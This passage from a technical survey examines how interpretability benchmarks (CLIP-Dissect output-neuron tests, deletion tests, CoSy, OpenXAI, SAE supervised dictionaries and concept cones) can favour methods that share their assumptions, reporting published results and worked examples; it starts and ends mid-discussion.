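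Accuracy also depends on the choice of images. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 46.2%. Even so, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably CLIP and ResNet-50 both responded to faintly heron-like features in those pictures. This led to the right name here, but when two separately trained models respond alike to images that don't contain the concept, they can also share errors.

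The CLIP encoder is a third overlap, since CLIP-Dissect and one of the two scores use the same kind of model. If CLIP places two words close together because they tend to occur with similar pictures, CLIP-Dissect may pick the wrong one, and the CLIP score will then rate the mistake as nearly correct. This doesn't seem to have decided the outcome, because the table shows CLIP-Dissect also beating both other methods by a wide margin on the mpnet score.

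The order of the other two depends on the encoder. MILAN(b) is ahead of Network Dissection by CLIP similarity (0.7080 to 0.6929) but behind it by mpnet (0.2788 to 0.2952). CLIP-Dissect's results with Broden's labels and with 3,000 common words swap places in the same way. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, reran the comparison and got slightly different numbers but the same swap between MILAN(b) and Network Dissection. Neither of these two methods uses CLIP to name neurons, so the swap isn't evidence that CLIP similarity favours methods that use CLIP. But because the order changes with the encoder, a lead of 0.015 on one encoder is weak evidence that a method is better.

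### Ranking metrics on neurons with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues, whose NeuronEval framework describes how to score a unit against a concept, used output neurons for a different purpose, to find out which metric is best at recognising a correct concept. They paired every neuron with every candidate concept, scored each pair with each metric, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Their summary figure, the area under a precision–recall curve, is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for guessing. They tuned each metric on 5% of the neurons and reported results for the other 95%, so that settings were not chosen on the test neurons.

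Pearson correlation had the highest average score, 0.88, across ten setups, most of which used output neurons. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and a rank-based form of correlation 0.09.

These averages do not show that testing on output neurons alone can miss large differences between metrics. On the 1,000 output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, 14 of the 17 metrics scored above 0.99, including recall. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 units for broader categories that each cover several classes. Recall's score fell from 0.999 to 0.083, while correlation's fell only to 0.940. A variant of the precision–recall measure dropped from first place to fifteenth.

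ImageNet's classes are meant to be separate, so the original 1,000 neurons never require a metric to distinguish a concept from a broader version of itself. Recall can't make this distinction, and in the six-animal example it gave "animal" the same score as "pet". The concepts of hidden neurons probably overlap more than ImageNet's classes do, so a metric that does perfectly on output neurons may still fail on hidden ones.

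When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the human labels for the enlarged set with labels from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, correlation no longer ranked first and recall rose to 0.576. They warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones and that readers shouldn't rely too heavily on this ranking.

### Does success carry over to hidden neurons?

Training gives each output neuron its own target, but requires only that the hidden neurons together lead to the right class scores. A hidden neuron may therefore respond to a colour, a texture, part of an object, or several unrelated things.

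Oikarinen and Weng describe failures of CLIP-Dissect in early layers. It labelled one neuron "zebra" when the neuron probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. It missed that a third responds to white backgrounds. A tendency to name whole objects does not lower a method's score on ImageNet's output neurons, because nearly every correct label there is an object, including "zebra" for one neuron.

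To check hidden neurons directly, Oikarinen and Weng had two raters judge whether CLIP-Dissect's descriptions fitted each neuron's ten most activating images. The average score was 0.655, on a scale from 0 (no description fits) to 1 (every description fits). This isn't directly comparable with 95% accuracy on output neurons, because some hidden neurons may have no simple description and the two raters agreed on only 68% of the neurons. In a larger crowdsourced study, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 3.57 out of 5, while randomly chosen descriptions averaged 2.61. Human ratings of hidden neurons are evidently noisy, which is one reason researchers keep returning to output neurons.

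Ji and colleagues tested seven methods on both the output neurons and the penultimate neurons of ResNet-50. For the penultimate layer, they generated new images from each proposed concept and measured how reliably these activated the neuron, which they call the activation rate. The seven methods included their own, SIEVE, and two others that also use CLIP, FALCON and WWW. FALCON contrasts a neuron's top images with similar images that fail to activate it. WWW (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) subtracts each image's similarity to an empty phrase such as "a photo of" before comparing words.

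| Method | CLIP similarity, output neurons | mpnet similarity, output neurons | Activation rate, penultimate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 0.7914 | 0.4547 | 86.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7868 | 0.4462 | 57.9% |
| WWW | 0.7713 | 0.4463 | 50.2% |
| DnD | 0.7595 | 0.4371 | 51.5% |
| Network Dissection | 0.7073 | 0.3256 | 45.0% |
| MILAN(b) | 0.7192 | 0.3089 | 46.1% |
| FALCON | 0.7031 | 0.2193 | 46.3% |

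(SIEVE, CLIP-Dissect and WWW chose from 3,000 common words.)

The same four methods lead on both layers, so the output test gives some information about hidden neurons, but it is much less useful for finer distinctions between methods. CLIP-Dissect and WWW are nearly tied by mpnet but almost eight points apart on the penultimate layer. FALCON is far behind Network Dissection by mpnet but slightly ahead of it on the penultimate layer. SIEVE's large lead deserves some caution because SIEVE discards concepts whose generated images fail to activate the neuron, which selects for the quantity in the last column.

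Rerunning a method can also change its score by more than the gap between the leading methods. CLIP-Dissect with 3,000 common words had an mpnet score of 0.4161 in the original paper and 0.4462 in the rerun. That difference of 0.03 is larger than the 0.018 between the first- and fourth-ranked methods.

The best defence of the output test is that the alternatives have problems too. Few other natural units have a target that people fixed in advance, which is why CoSy, a benchmark of neuron descriptions, also relies on output neurons. For a hidden neuron, someone first has to decide which concept is correct. In their sanity checks on hidden neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the concept with the highest IoU. One check removes half of a concept's positive labels, which should lower the metric's score. In a ResNet-18 scene classifier, IoU passed this check for 99.8% of the neurons in the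 last hidden layer but for only 56.8% of the output neurons, whose concepts came from class names.

Part of that gap may be circular, since IoU was used to choose the concepts on which it did so well. Circularity can't explain all of it, because the cutoff for a high activation also differed between the two layers. Correlation, which was not used to choose the concepts, passed for at least 99% of the neurons in both layers.

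### Output neurons that respond to backgrounds

Even for an output neuron, the class name may leave out what the neuron responds to. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for classes in which a classifier relies on spurious features, meaning things that often appear with an object but aren't part of it. One such class is "drake", the male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drake photographs in their set. Adding noise to regions with spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

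Singla and Feizi studied 232 ImageNet classes and found at least one spurious feature in 93 of them. In 34 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than adding noise to some genuine part of the object. These shares may not hold for all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi picked classes on which models do especially well or badly.

Whether "drake" is the wrong label for the drake neuron depends on the label's purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues want an explanation to predict which inputs activate a unit, and for ordinary photographs "drake" probably does this better than "water", since most pictures of water show no drake. But the label would mislead someone who wants to know which property drives the neuron. The difference between these purposes matters for pictures of a drake standing in a field or of an empty pond, and a test set in which drakes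 are nearly always on water contains few such pictures.

If the second purpose is the one that matters, the class-name rule can reverse a ranking. A method that correctly answers "water" loses a point, while a method that always answers with the class name scores 100%, because the rule is built on the same assumption, that each output neuron stands for its class. Any method limited to the class names is also built on this assumption, since "water" isn't on the list. CLIP-Dissect's 95% therefore can't show how often an output neuron depends on the background.

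### Labels passed back through the weights

To find out which features each class relies on, Singla and Feizi needed labels for hidden neurons. Their label rule combines the final layer's weights with human judgement:

1. They take a ResNet-50 that has learned to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret.
2. For each class i, they average the activation of every penultimate neuron j over the training images that the network assigns to that class. They multiply this average by w_ij, the final-layer weight from neuron j to class i, and keep the five neurons with the largest products.
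3. Five crowd workers look at each neuron's top images, with heatmaps that mark where it responds. They decide whether it detects the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority verdict makes the feature "core" or "spurious" for that class.
4. For each neuron, 65 images of the class receive the same verdict automatically, and the neuron's heatmap marks the region.

This gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs, 160 of which the workers judged spurious, and a dataset of 52,521 images. To check step 4, other workers compared the highest- and lowest-ranking of the 65 images for each spurious feature. For 152 of the 160 features, most of these workers agreed that the heatmaps showed the same thing throughout.

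People supply the verdicts, but they judge only the top five features, which are selected using the network. The fourth and fifth neurons on the lists were spurious more often than the first three, and Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough search may need longer lists. Step 2 also depends on the network's predictions. If the network misclassifies some geese as drakes, those images affect which neurons count as important for "drake".

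A cruder rule would skip the workers and name a hidden neuron after the class to which it has the largest weight. Oikarinen and Weng show examples in which the largest weights of ResNet-50's final layer connect a hidden neuron and an output neuron with almost the same concept, but over all two million weights, the correlation between the size of a weight and the similarity of the two concepts is only r = 0.12. The p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with so many weights even a faint relationship produces a tiny p-value. The weight accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in similarity (r²). For the 50,000 largest weights, r is 0.258 and the share is about 7%.

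The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because CLIP-Dissect labelled the hidden neurons and its mistakes would weaken the measured relationship. But there is also good reason to expect a weak relationship, since each class score adds up contributions from 2,048 hidden neurons and one neuron can serve many classes. A neuron that detects wheels could have large weights to "minivan", "tractor" and "ambulance", though none of those names would describe it.

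Oikarinen and Weng also tried basing a benchmark on the weights. For each image, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class, took a method's description of that neuron, and chose the class name closest to the description. This gave the image's correct class 10.3% of the time with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, compared with 3.4% for Network Dissection and 2.3% for MILAN. They present this as evidence for CLIP-Dissect, but note that the top neuron often has a completely different role from the class.

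A method that looked at no images and simply named each hidden neuron after the class to which it has the largest weight would probably do very well on this benchmark, because the benchmark uses the same weights to choose which neuron to test. It would also label the wheel neuron "minivan". Errors shared by the method and the benchmark's labelling rule can inflate a score by up to the rule's error rate, so a rule that is wrong about most neurons could inflate scores greatly.

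WWW would have a similar advantage if someone used Salient ImageNet's feature lists to score concept-discovery methods, though Singla and Feizi didn't build them for that. In WWW, Ahn and colleagues find the neurons that matter to a class by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the class output and averaging the size of the result over images of the class. For penultimate neurons that feed a linear final layer, that gradient is the weight, so WWW would pick nearly the same neurons as step 2. The selections would differ slightly because WWW ignores the sign of the product and averages over images that belong to the class, whatever the network predicts for them. A method that found a real feature spread thinly over many neurons would lose points, because none of those neurons would make the top five.

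This advantage follows from the formulas and is not a measured result. It would affect only the choice of neurons, because WWW gets their names from CLIP. FALCON seems less exposed because, as Bai and colleagues describe it, it works from images, crops and CLIP, none of which requires the final layer's weights or the network's class predictions.

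## Scores that a method is built to maximise

A method may go beyond sharing a model or a word list with a benchmark and compute the same number that the benchmark reports, or one that must equal it. The benchmark's formula then acts as the label rule, and the method makes exactly the same errors as the rule, so it gets a perfect score however wrong it is.

### Deleting concepts at the penultimate layer

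A network can represent a concept without using it. Its activations may encode the grass in a zebra photograph even if the grass has no effect on the "zebra" score. Researchers therefore give each discovered concept an importance score and test these scores by deleting concepts and recording how the output changes. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) proved that at the penultimate layer some importance methods always get the best possible result on such tests.

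The core of the proof is short. A discovery method rewrites the activations h as a sum of concept directions v₁, v₂, and so on, each multiplied by a strength u₁, u₂, and so on. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of the activations, so

class score = w · h + b = u₁(w · v₁) + u₂(w · v₂) + … + b

We call w · v_i the concept's weight for the class. The gradient times input method multiplies the strength u_i by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score rises with u_i. In a weighted sum, that rate is the weight, so the importance of concept i is u_i(w · v_i). Deleting the concept means setting u_i to zero, which removes the term u_i(w · v_i) and leaves the other terms unchanged. The drop in the class score therefore equals the importance score.

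Suppose a photograph contains three concepts with strengths 2, 1 and 3, and their weights for "zebra" are 0.5, 2 and −0.1. With b = 0, the class score is 2.7.

| Concept | Strength | Weight | Gradient times input | Score after deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| stripes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| sky | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

The stripes contribute most. The sky counts slightly against "zebra", so deleting it raises the score.

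Fel and colleagues consider three tests. Deletion removes the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and a ranking does better if the class score falls quickly. Insertion starts with no concepts and adds them back. The third test, μFidelity, deletes random groups of concepts and correlates the total importance of each group with the drop in the output. In the example, deleting grass and stripes lowers the score by 3, stripes and sky by 1.7, and grass and sky by 0.7. Each drop equals the sum of the pair's importance scores, so the correlation is exactly 1. They prove in theorem 3.2 that this holds in general.

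The theorem covers four methods, which all reduce to the same ranking at this layer. Besides gradient times input, they are:

- occlusion, which deletes each concept and records the drop, and so is the deletion test itself applied to one concept at a time
- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between zero and the actual strengths, although here the gradient is the same everywhere
- RISE, which weakens concepts at random and averages the resulting class scores

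Other methods do worse for equally mechanical reasons. The plain gradient ignores how strongly a concept is present. If the photograph had more grass, with a strength of 6, the grass would contribute 3 and the stripes 2, but the plain gradient would still rank the stripes first. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when random noise changes the strengths. It gives every concept an importance of zero, because the gradient of a weighted sum is constant.

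A deletion test at the penultimate layer thus confirms the four methods by construction. It can catch a bug in the code, but it can't provide evidence that the importance scores are right in any sense beyond the arithmetic. It also doesn't test the concepts, since the identity holds for any set of directions, even random ones.

The identity also applies only to activations rebuilt from the concepts, which can differ a lot from the real ones. Fel and colleagues favour non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes activations as sums of parts that can't be negative. On ResNet-50, the activations it rebuilt had a relative error of 0.57. If the network relies on something the discovered concepts leave out, the test never deletes it, and the importance scores for those concepts still look perfect.

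### Why the result doesn't extend to earlier layers

Fel and colleagues stress that their proof depends on linearity and so holds only at the penultimate layer. Concepts in earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps before they affect the output. Suppose two of them, with strengths 3 and 0.5, feed a unit that outputs their sum but can't exceed 1. Their sum is 3.5, so a small change in either strength leaves the output at 1, and gradient times input gives both concepts an importance of zero. But deleting the first concept lowers the unit's output from 1 to 0.5.

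When Fel and colleagues ran the three tests at four depths of ResNet-50, the average score of eight importance methods improved towards the output. They concluded that importance estimates are more faithful in later layers. Part of the improvement may occur because the network is closer to linear between a later layer and the output, which would make the methods and the tests agree whatever the quality of the concepts. Their case for using a late layer also rests on measures of the concepts themselves, such as their stability across subsets of the data, which tended to favour the last layer.

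### When a benchmark can rely on the theorem

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to choose an importance method for a different kind of benchmark, which measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict a text classifier's output. The language model first sees the task and the classifier's most important concepts, each represented by a few words. In most versions it also sees some texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output on new texts, this time without explanations. The score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's.

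This procedure needs importance scores to decide which concepts to show. Poché and colleagues chose gradient times input, citing theorem 3.2. The choice is legitimate because they split their classifiers at the penultimate layer, as the theorem requires, and use the same importance method for every concept-discovery method they compare. Their final score is also separate from the deletion tests, since a language model can fail to predict the classifier's outputs even when every importance score is exact.

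The theorem covers a concept's importance for a single input at the penultimate layer, and it is not evidence that the resulting explanations are good. Poché and colleagues note that their framework can work at other layers, but the choice of importance method would need new support there. To get a concept's importance for a whole class, they take its highest importance over all the training texts that the classifier assigns to the class. This is a reasonable way to pick concepts to display, but the proof doesn't establish that it is the best one.

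### INVERT and the score used by CoSy

A method can also aim at a benchmark's score without any guarantee of reaching it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, devised a test for descriptions of neurons that doesn't require anyone to know the correct description. It has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, for example "striped".
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the evaluator records the neuron's activation on each.
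3. A score compares the two groups of activations.

Two scores compare a neuron's activations on generated and control images. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the share of generated-control image pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Mean activation difference (MAD) subtracts the average activation on control images from the average on generated images, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations.

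Suppose the control activations are 1, 2 and 3 and the generated images produce activations of 2.5 and 4. The generated image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83, and MAD is (3.25 − 2)/1 = 1.25. If the 4 were a 40, AUC would stay at 0.83 because it depends only on the order of the activations, but MAD would rise to 19.25 because it increases with the size of the generated activations.

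Kopf and colleagues tested the procedure on output neurons, whose class names serve as true descriptions. For 50 output neurons of ResNet18, the true descriptions had an average AUC of 0.98, and randomly chosen ones had 0.47. The corresponding MAD scores were 6.46 and −0.11. Three other classifiers gave similar results. They also checked that output neurons respond to generated pictures much as they do to real photographs of the same class.

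This is good evidence that CoSy can separate a correct description from an unrelated one, but weaker evidence that it can separate "sea lion" from "seal", because a randomly chosen class is rarely that similar to the correct one. Descriptions from competing methods often differ by small details like this.

INVERT, one of the tested methods, searches labelled images for the concept with the highest AUC, meaning the one whose presence best separates images that activate the neuron strongly from those that don't. CLIP-Dissect instead maximises SoftWPMI, which depends on the most strongly activating images. The table compares them on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six models.

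| Model (training data) | INVERT, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.62 | 4.98 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.70 | 4.59 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 2.21 | 2.52 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 3.54 | 3.73 |

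INVERT leads on four models and ties on one when scored by AUC, but CLIP-Dissect leads on five when the score is MAD. Kopf and colleagues warn that INVERT "may be biased towards AUC", and its better ranking under AUC is consistent with that.

The evidence for an advantage is thin, however. On the three models where INVERT leads on AUC but CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD, the AUC gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03. If we treat the two methods' scores as independent, both the AUC and the MAD gaps on these models are about one standard error or less, because scores vary so much between neurons. The two largest AUC gaps are on ViT-B/16, where INVERT leads, and on DINO, where CLIP-Dissect leads, and the same method leads on MAD in each case. If INVERT's objective gives it an advantage, the advantage seems small, and it wasn't enough for INVERT to lead on DINO.

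MAD isn't neutral either, since a method that concentrates on a neuron's strongest activations, as CLIP-Dissect does, may well find concepts with a high MAD. The methods also had different vocabularies. INVERT could use only the dataset's labels, while CLIP-Dissect could also use 20,000 common words. A cleaner comparison would run INVERT twice with the same vocabulary, once maximising AUC and once maximising MAD, to see whether each version does best on the score it maximises.

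INVERT searches real images and CoSy scores generated ones, whereas SIEVE used generated images both to filter its concepts and to measure its high activation rate. Using different kinds of images guards against lucky matches, but INVERT and CoSy still share the assumption that a good description is one with a high AUC.

### Completeness as a target and a result

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a concept-discovery method together with ConceptSHAP, a way to measure each concept's importance. Both depend on a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available. To compute it, they train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations and feed the result through the rest of the original network. Then

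completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right on 90% of inputs, guessing is right on 10%, and a version given only the concepts is right on 74%, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. ConceptSHAP divides this total among the concepts according to how much each one adds, averaged over the possible combinations of the others.

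The discovery method of Yeh and colleagues searches for concepts that make the correct class as probable as possible, which is a smooth stand-in for completeness. A second term favours concepts whose examples are similar to each other and keeps different concepts apart. Yeh and colleagues report that their method has the highest completeness on two image datasets, while a version without the completeness term scores much lower. These results show that the optimisation works, but they can't show that a person would recognise the concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out that very complete concepts may make no sense to people.

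Their better evidence comes from a test with a different score. They generated images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels, so the relevant concepts were known in advance. Participants looked at the image patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape they had in common. With the completeness-based method, participants identified all five relevant shapes. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, and 3.8 with a clustering method. This result doesn't follow from the method's objective, but each method had only eight participants. The setting was also favourable, because five shapes determined every label, and a short list of nameable concepts may not do the same for real photographs.

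### Coefficients as the true explanation

The choice of formula can decide the whole ranking. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) benchmarks methods that explain predictions through input features, such as a loan applicant's income, instead of concepts. One part uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The benchmark treats these coefficients as the features' true importance.

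One of its measures is the share of feature pairs that a method puts in the same order as the coefficients do. These are the results on a dataset of home-equity loans:

| Method | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| plain gradient | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 |
| integrated gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.923 |
| SHAP | 0.603 |
| gradient times input | 0.599 |
| random scores | 0.500 |

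Gradient times input, which can't be beaten in the deletion tests at the penultimate layer, does only slightly better than random scores here. Both models are weighted sums, so the reversal comes from the definition of importance. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of coefficients, or a multiple of it once the sum becomes a probability, which gives the plain gradient a perfect score. Gradient times input also takes account of the feature's value. In the photograph with more grass, it would rank the grass first while the coefficients rank the stripes first. (Integrated gradients does well on both tests, apparently because OpenXAI's version doesn't multiply by the input.)

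LIME's score of 0.923 is more informative. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions on slightly altered inputs, so on logistic regression it estimates the coefficients, and the missing 0.077 reflects estimation error. SHAP measures how a feature's value changes the prediction compared with a typical value. Its low score mainly shows that this quantity differs from the coefficients.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that the coefficients give every input the same correct explanation, although the methods are supposed to explain individual predictions. They argue that a metric shouldn't make the same assumptions as the methods it tests. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenXAI's choice of the coefficients as the correct explanation favours gradient methods and LIME, because these methods can recover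 the coefficients exactly.

OpenXAI's second kind of score measures how much the prediction changes when the features that a method ranks highest are altered. On the home-equity data, the plain gradient again scores much higher (0.076) than gradient times input (0.046). If the alterations are about equally large for every feature, a feature's effect is again proportional to its coefficient, so the second score doesn't independently confirm the first. Rawal and colleagues suspect that such scores may "simply encode a preference for particular explainers".

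The critics' own proposals could create a new overlap. Their evaluation method, AXE, gives a high score to an explanation whose top-ranked features predict the model's output well. *Rule of Thumb* proposes an explanation method that defines important features in much the same way. A comparison with SHAP using AXE would therefore favour that method, much as OpenXAI favours the plain gradient.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, partly defends using simple models. When a benchmark takes its correct answers from the training data, a method can lose points for accurately describing a model that learned something else. Reading the answers from the model itself avoids this. But he agrees that coefficients alone don't explain individual predictions, and he prefers the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Akhavan Rahnama,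 Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, had already proposed using these products for logistic regression, where they add up to the log odds of the prediction.

That change would give a different correct answer for each input, but it would also give gradient times input a perfect score by construction. Both definitions are defensible because they answer different questions. For a loan applicant, a coefficient is how much the model's score would change if a feature rose by one unit, while the product is how much the feature's current value adds to the score. A benchmark based on one definition can compare methods aimed at that definition, but it can't show that a method aimed at the other is inaccurate. Akhavan Rahnama also cautions that a method that explains simple models well may not do so for complex ones.

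### When maximising the score is no fault

A developer can fairly defend building a method to maximise a score when that score measures what the user wants. Researchers train classifiers to be accurate and then measure their accuracy on new images, and nobody calls this circular. Similarly, gradient times input is the right method for someone who wants to know how much the "zebra" score depends on a concept at the penultimate layer, and its perfect result on deletion tests is no reason for suspicion.

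The reply also works when separate evidence links the score to the user's goal, as the shape experiment does for completeness in that setting, but it fails when the score is only a proxy and that link is missing. For example, PCA provably has the smallest possible average squared error among methods that rebuild activations from a fixed number of directions. As expected, Fel and colleagues found that PCA had the lowest error on ResNet-50, at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering.

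PCA reconstructs activations best, so it is the right choice for someone who wants to compress them. But when Poché and colleagues measured how well explanations helped GPT-4o-mini predict a classifier's outputs, NMF came first overall, while PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation at all. With two Gemini models, tested on a smaller set of experiments, NMF again came first, and PCA and singular value decomposition ranked behind the other discovery methods. The experiments used text classifiers, and language models stood in for human users, so the ranking may not carry over to people looking at images.

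## Reference features that assume concepts are linear directions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers score SAEs against substitutes. They may compute reference features from the activations using known attributes, borrow the directions a CBM has learned, or generate artificial activations from features they made up. All these methods represent activations as sums of directions, as an SAE does. If a network stores a concept in some other form, the reference and the SAE can both miss it, and the SAE's score doesn't fall. This shared assumption matters most when a benchmark rewards agreement with the reference features, and less when the score depends on the network's behaviour.

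### Features computed from known attributes

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 Small relies on these attributes for the task.

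Their supervised feature dictionary contains one vector for every value of every attribute. For sentences whose answer is Mary, it is

feature(answer = Mary) = mean activation when the answer is Mary − mean activation over all sentences

To rebuild an activation, they start from the overall mean and add the three features that apply:

activation ≈ overall mean + feature(answer) + feature(repeated name) + feature(order)

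An SAE uses the same kind of sum, but it learns its features without attribute labels. Each feature's strength can also vary from input to input, whereas in the supervised dictionary a feature is either on or off.

This addition can leave out information about combinations of attributes. Suppose the answer is Mary or John, in first or second position, and all four combinations are equally common. One neuron outputs 1 for "Mary, first" and "John, second", and 0 for the other two. Its mean is 0.5 overall, for each name and for each position, so every feature is zero for this neuron. The dictionary therefore always rebuilds it as 0.5 and loses its information about the combination. Makelov and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the mean features of an attribute shrink to zero if no linear classifier can detect that attribute in the activations.

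They apply three tests to the supervised dictionary and to SAEs. In the first, they replace activations with their reconstructions and check whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". They also subtract the reconstructions from the activations and check whether the preference disappears. The second test edits an attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Alice, they subtract Mary's feature, add Alice's, and check whether the model predicts the same next word as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Alice. The third test compares the sentences that activate a feature with the sentences that have some attribute value, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

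The supervised features get a perfect F1 by definition, because each one is on exactly when its attribute has the right value. Their score on the third test is therefore not evidence that the network uses them. The first two tests are more informative because the model's predictions determine the result, and an SAE can do well on them with features quite unlike the reference.

Basic SAEs trained on sentences from this task did well on the first test but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Two newer types, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive at editing, especially when the evaluator could pick the two features that worked best for each edit. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both tests. An SAE whose directions Makelov and colleagues froze at their random starting values was significantly worse at editing, so having the same additive form as the reference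 isn't enough to succeed.

The main remaining overlap is in the attributes. Makelov and colleagues impose the attributes against which they evaluate SAEs, and they describe this as a central limitation. The editing test also has a loophole. An SAE with a separate feature for each of the roughly 100,000 combinations of the two names and their order could change any attribute by swapping one feature for another, without having separated the attributes at all. To catch this, Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the activation each edit replaces.

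### Automating the search for reference features

To use their method, someone must know which parts of the model do the task. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automate the search for those parts. They compare the model's outputs on pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute, and use gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads (the components that move information between words) contributes to the change. They keep the connections with the largest estimated effects, check groups of them by disabling them, and compute a supervised dictionary from 10,000 sentences at the places that remain. Unlike the original dictionary, theirs can give features different strengths.

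On the task with Mary and John, the SAGE dictionary scored above 0.95 on both parts of the first test in GPT-2 Small, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs did much worse. Even with 16 feature changes per edit, they mostly failed to change the repeated name or the order. A second task, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, gave similar results in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B. With two feature changes, the larger of two Gemma SAEs made the correct edit in about 25% of cases, and the smaller in about 5%.

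The high scores of the supervised dictionaries show that sums of directions work well at the chosen components, but not that those components are typical. Venhoff and colleagues search for components where they expect the relevant features to be linear, and then measure how well linear features work there. If the model handles a concept in another way, either the concept would lower the dictionary's score or the search would exclude it, in which case the benchmark would never test an SAE on it.

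The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but were tested on the outputs of single attention heads. To adapt them, Venhoff and colleagues selected SAE features that point in a similar direction to the head's output and refitted their strengths. This avoids training a new SAE for every head, but some of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from the SAEs. The conversion probably isn't the whole explanation, because the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on web text, directly on the components they tested, were also poor at editing. SAGE omits the third test because supervised dictionaries pass it "tautologically".

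### Directions borrowed from a concept bottleneck model

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compare SAEs with CBMs on image models. A CBM computes each concept score from a weighted sum of activations, and the list of weights is a direction in activation space. An SAE also has a set of directions. The concept cone of either model is the set of all vectors made by adding its directions in non-negative amounts. They argue that if the SAE has found the concepts that people labelled, a few of its directions should be enough to rebuild each CBM direction.

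Their most direct measure of this is Coverage. They approximate each CBM direction as closely as possible with a few SAE directions, using only non-negative coefficients, then divide the total squared length of the approximations by that of the originals. They also fit a linear model that predicts the CBM's concept scores from the SAE's activations, and report R², the share of variation the model explains. Other measures compare individual directions, or compare which concepts are most active on the same image.

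To check these measures, they compared a trained TopK SAE with one that had random weights.

| Network and dataset | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
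| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

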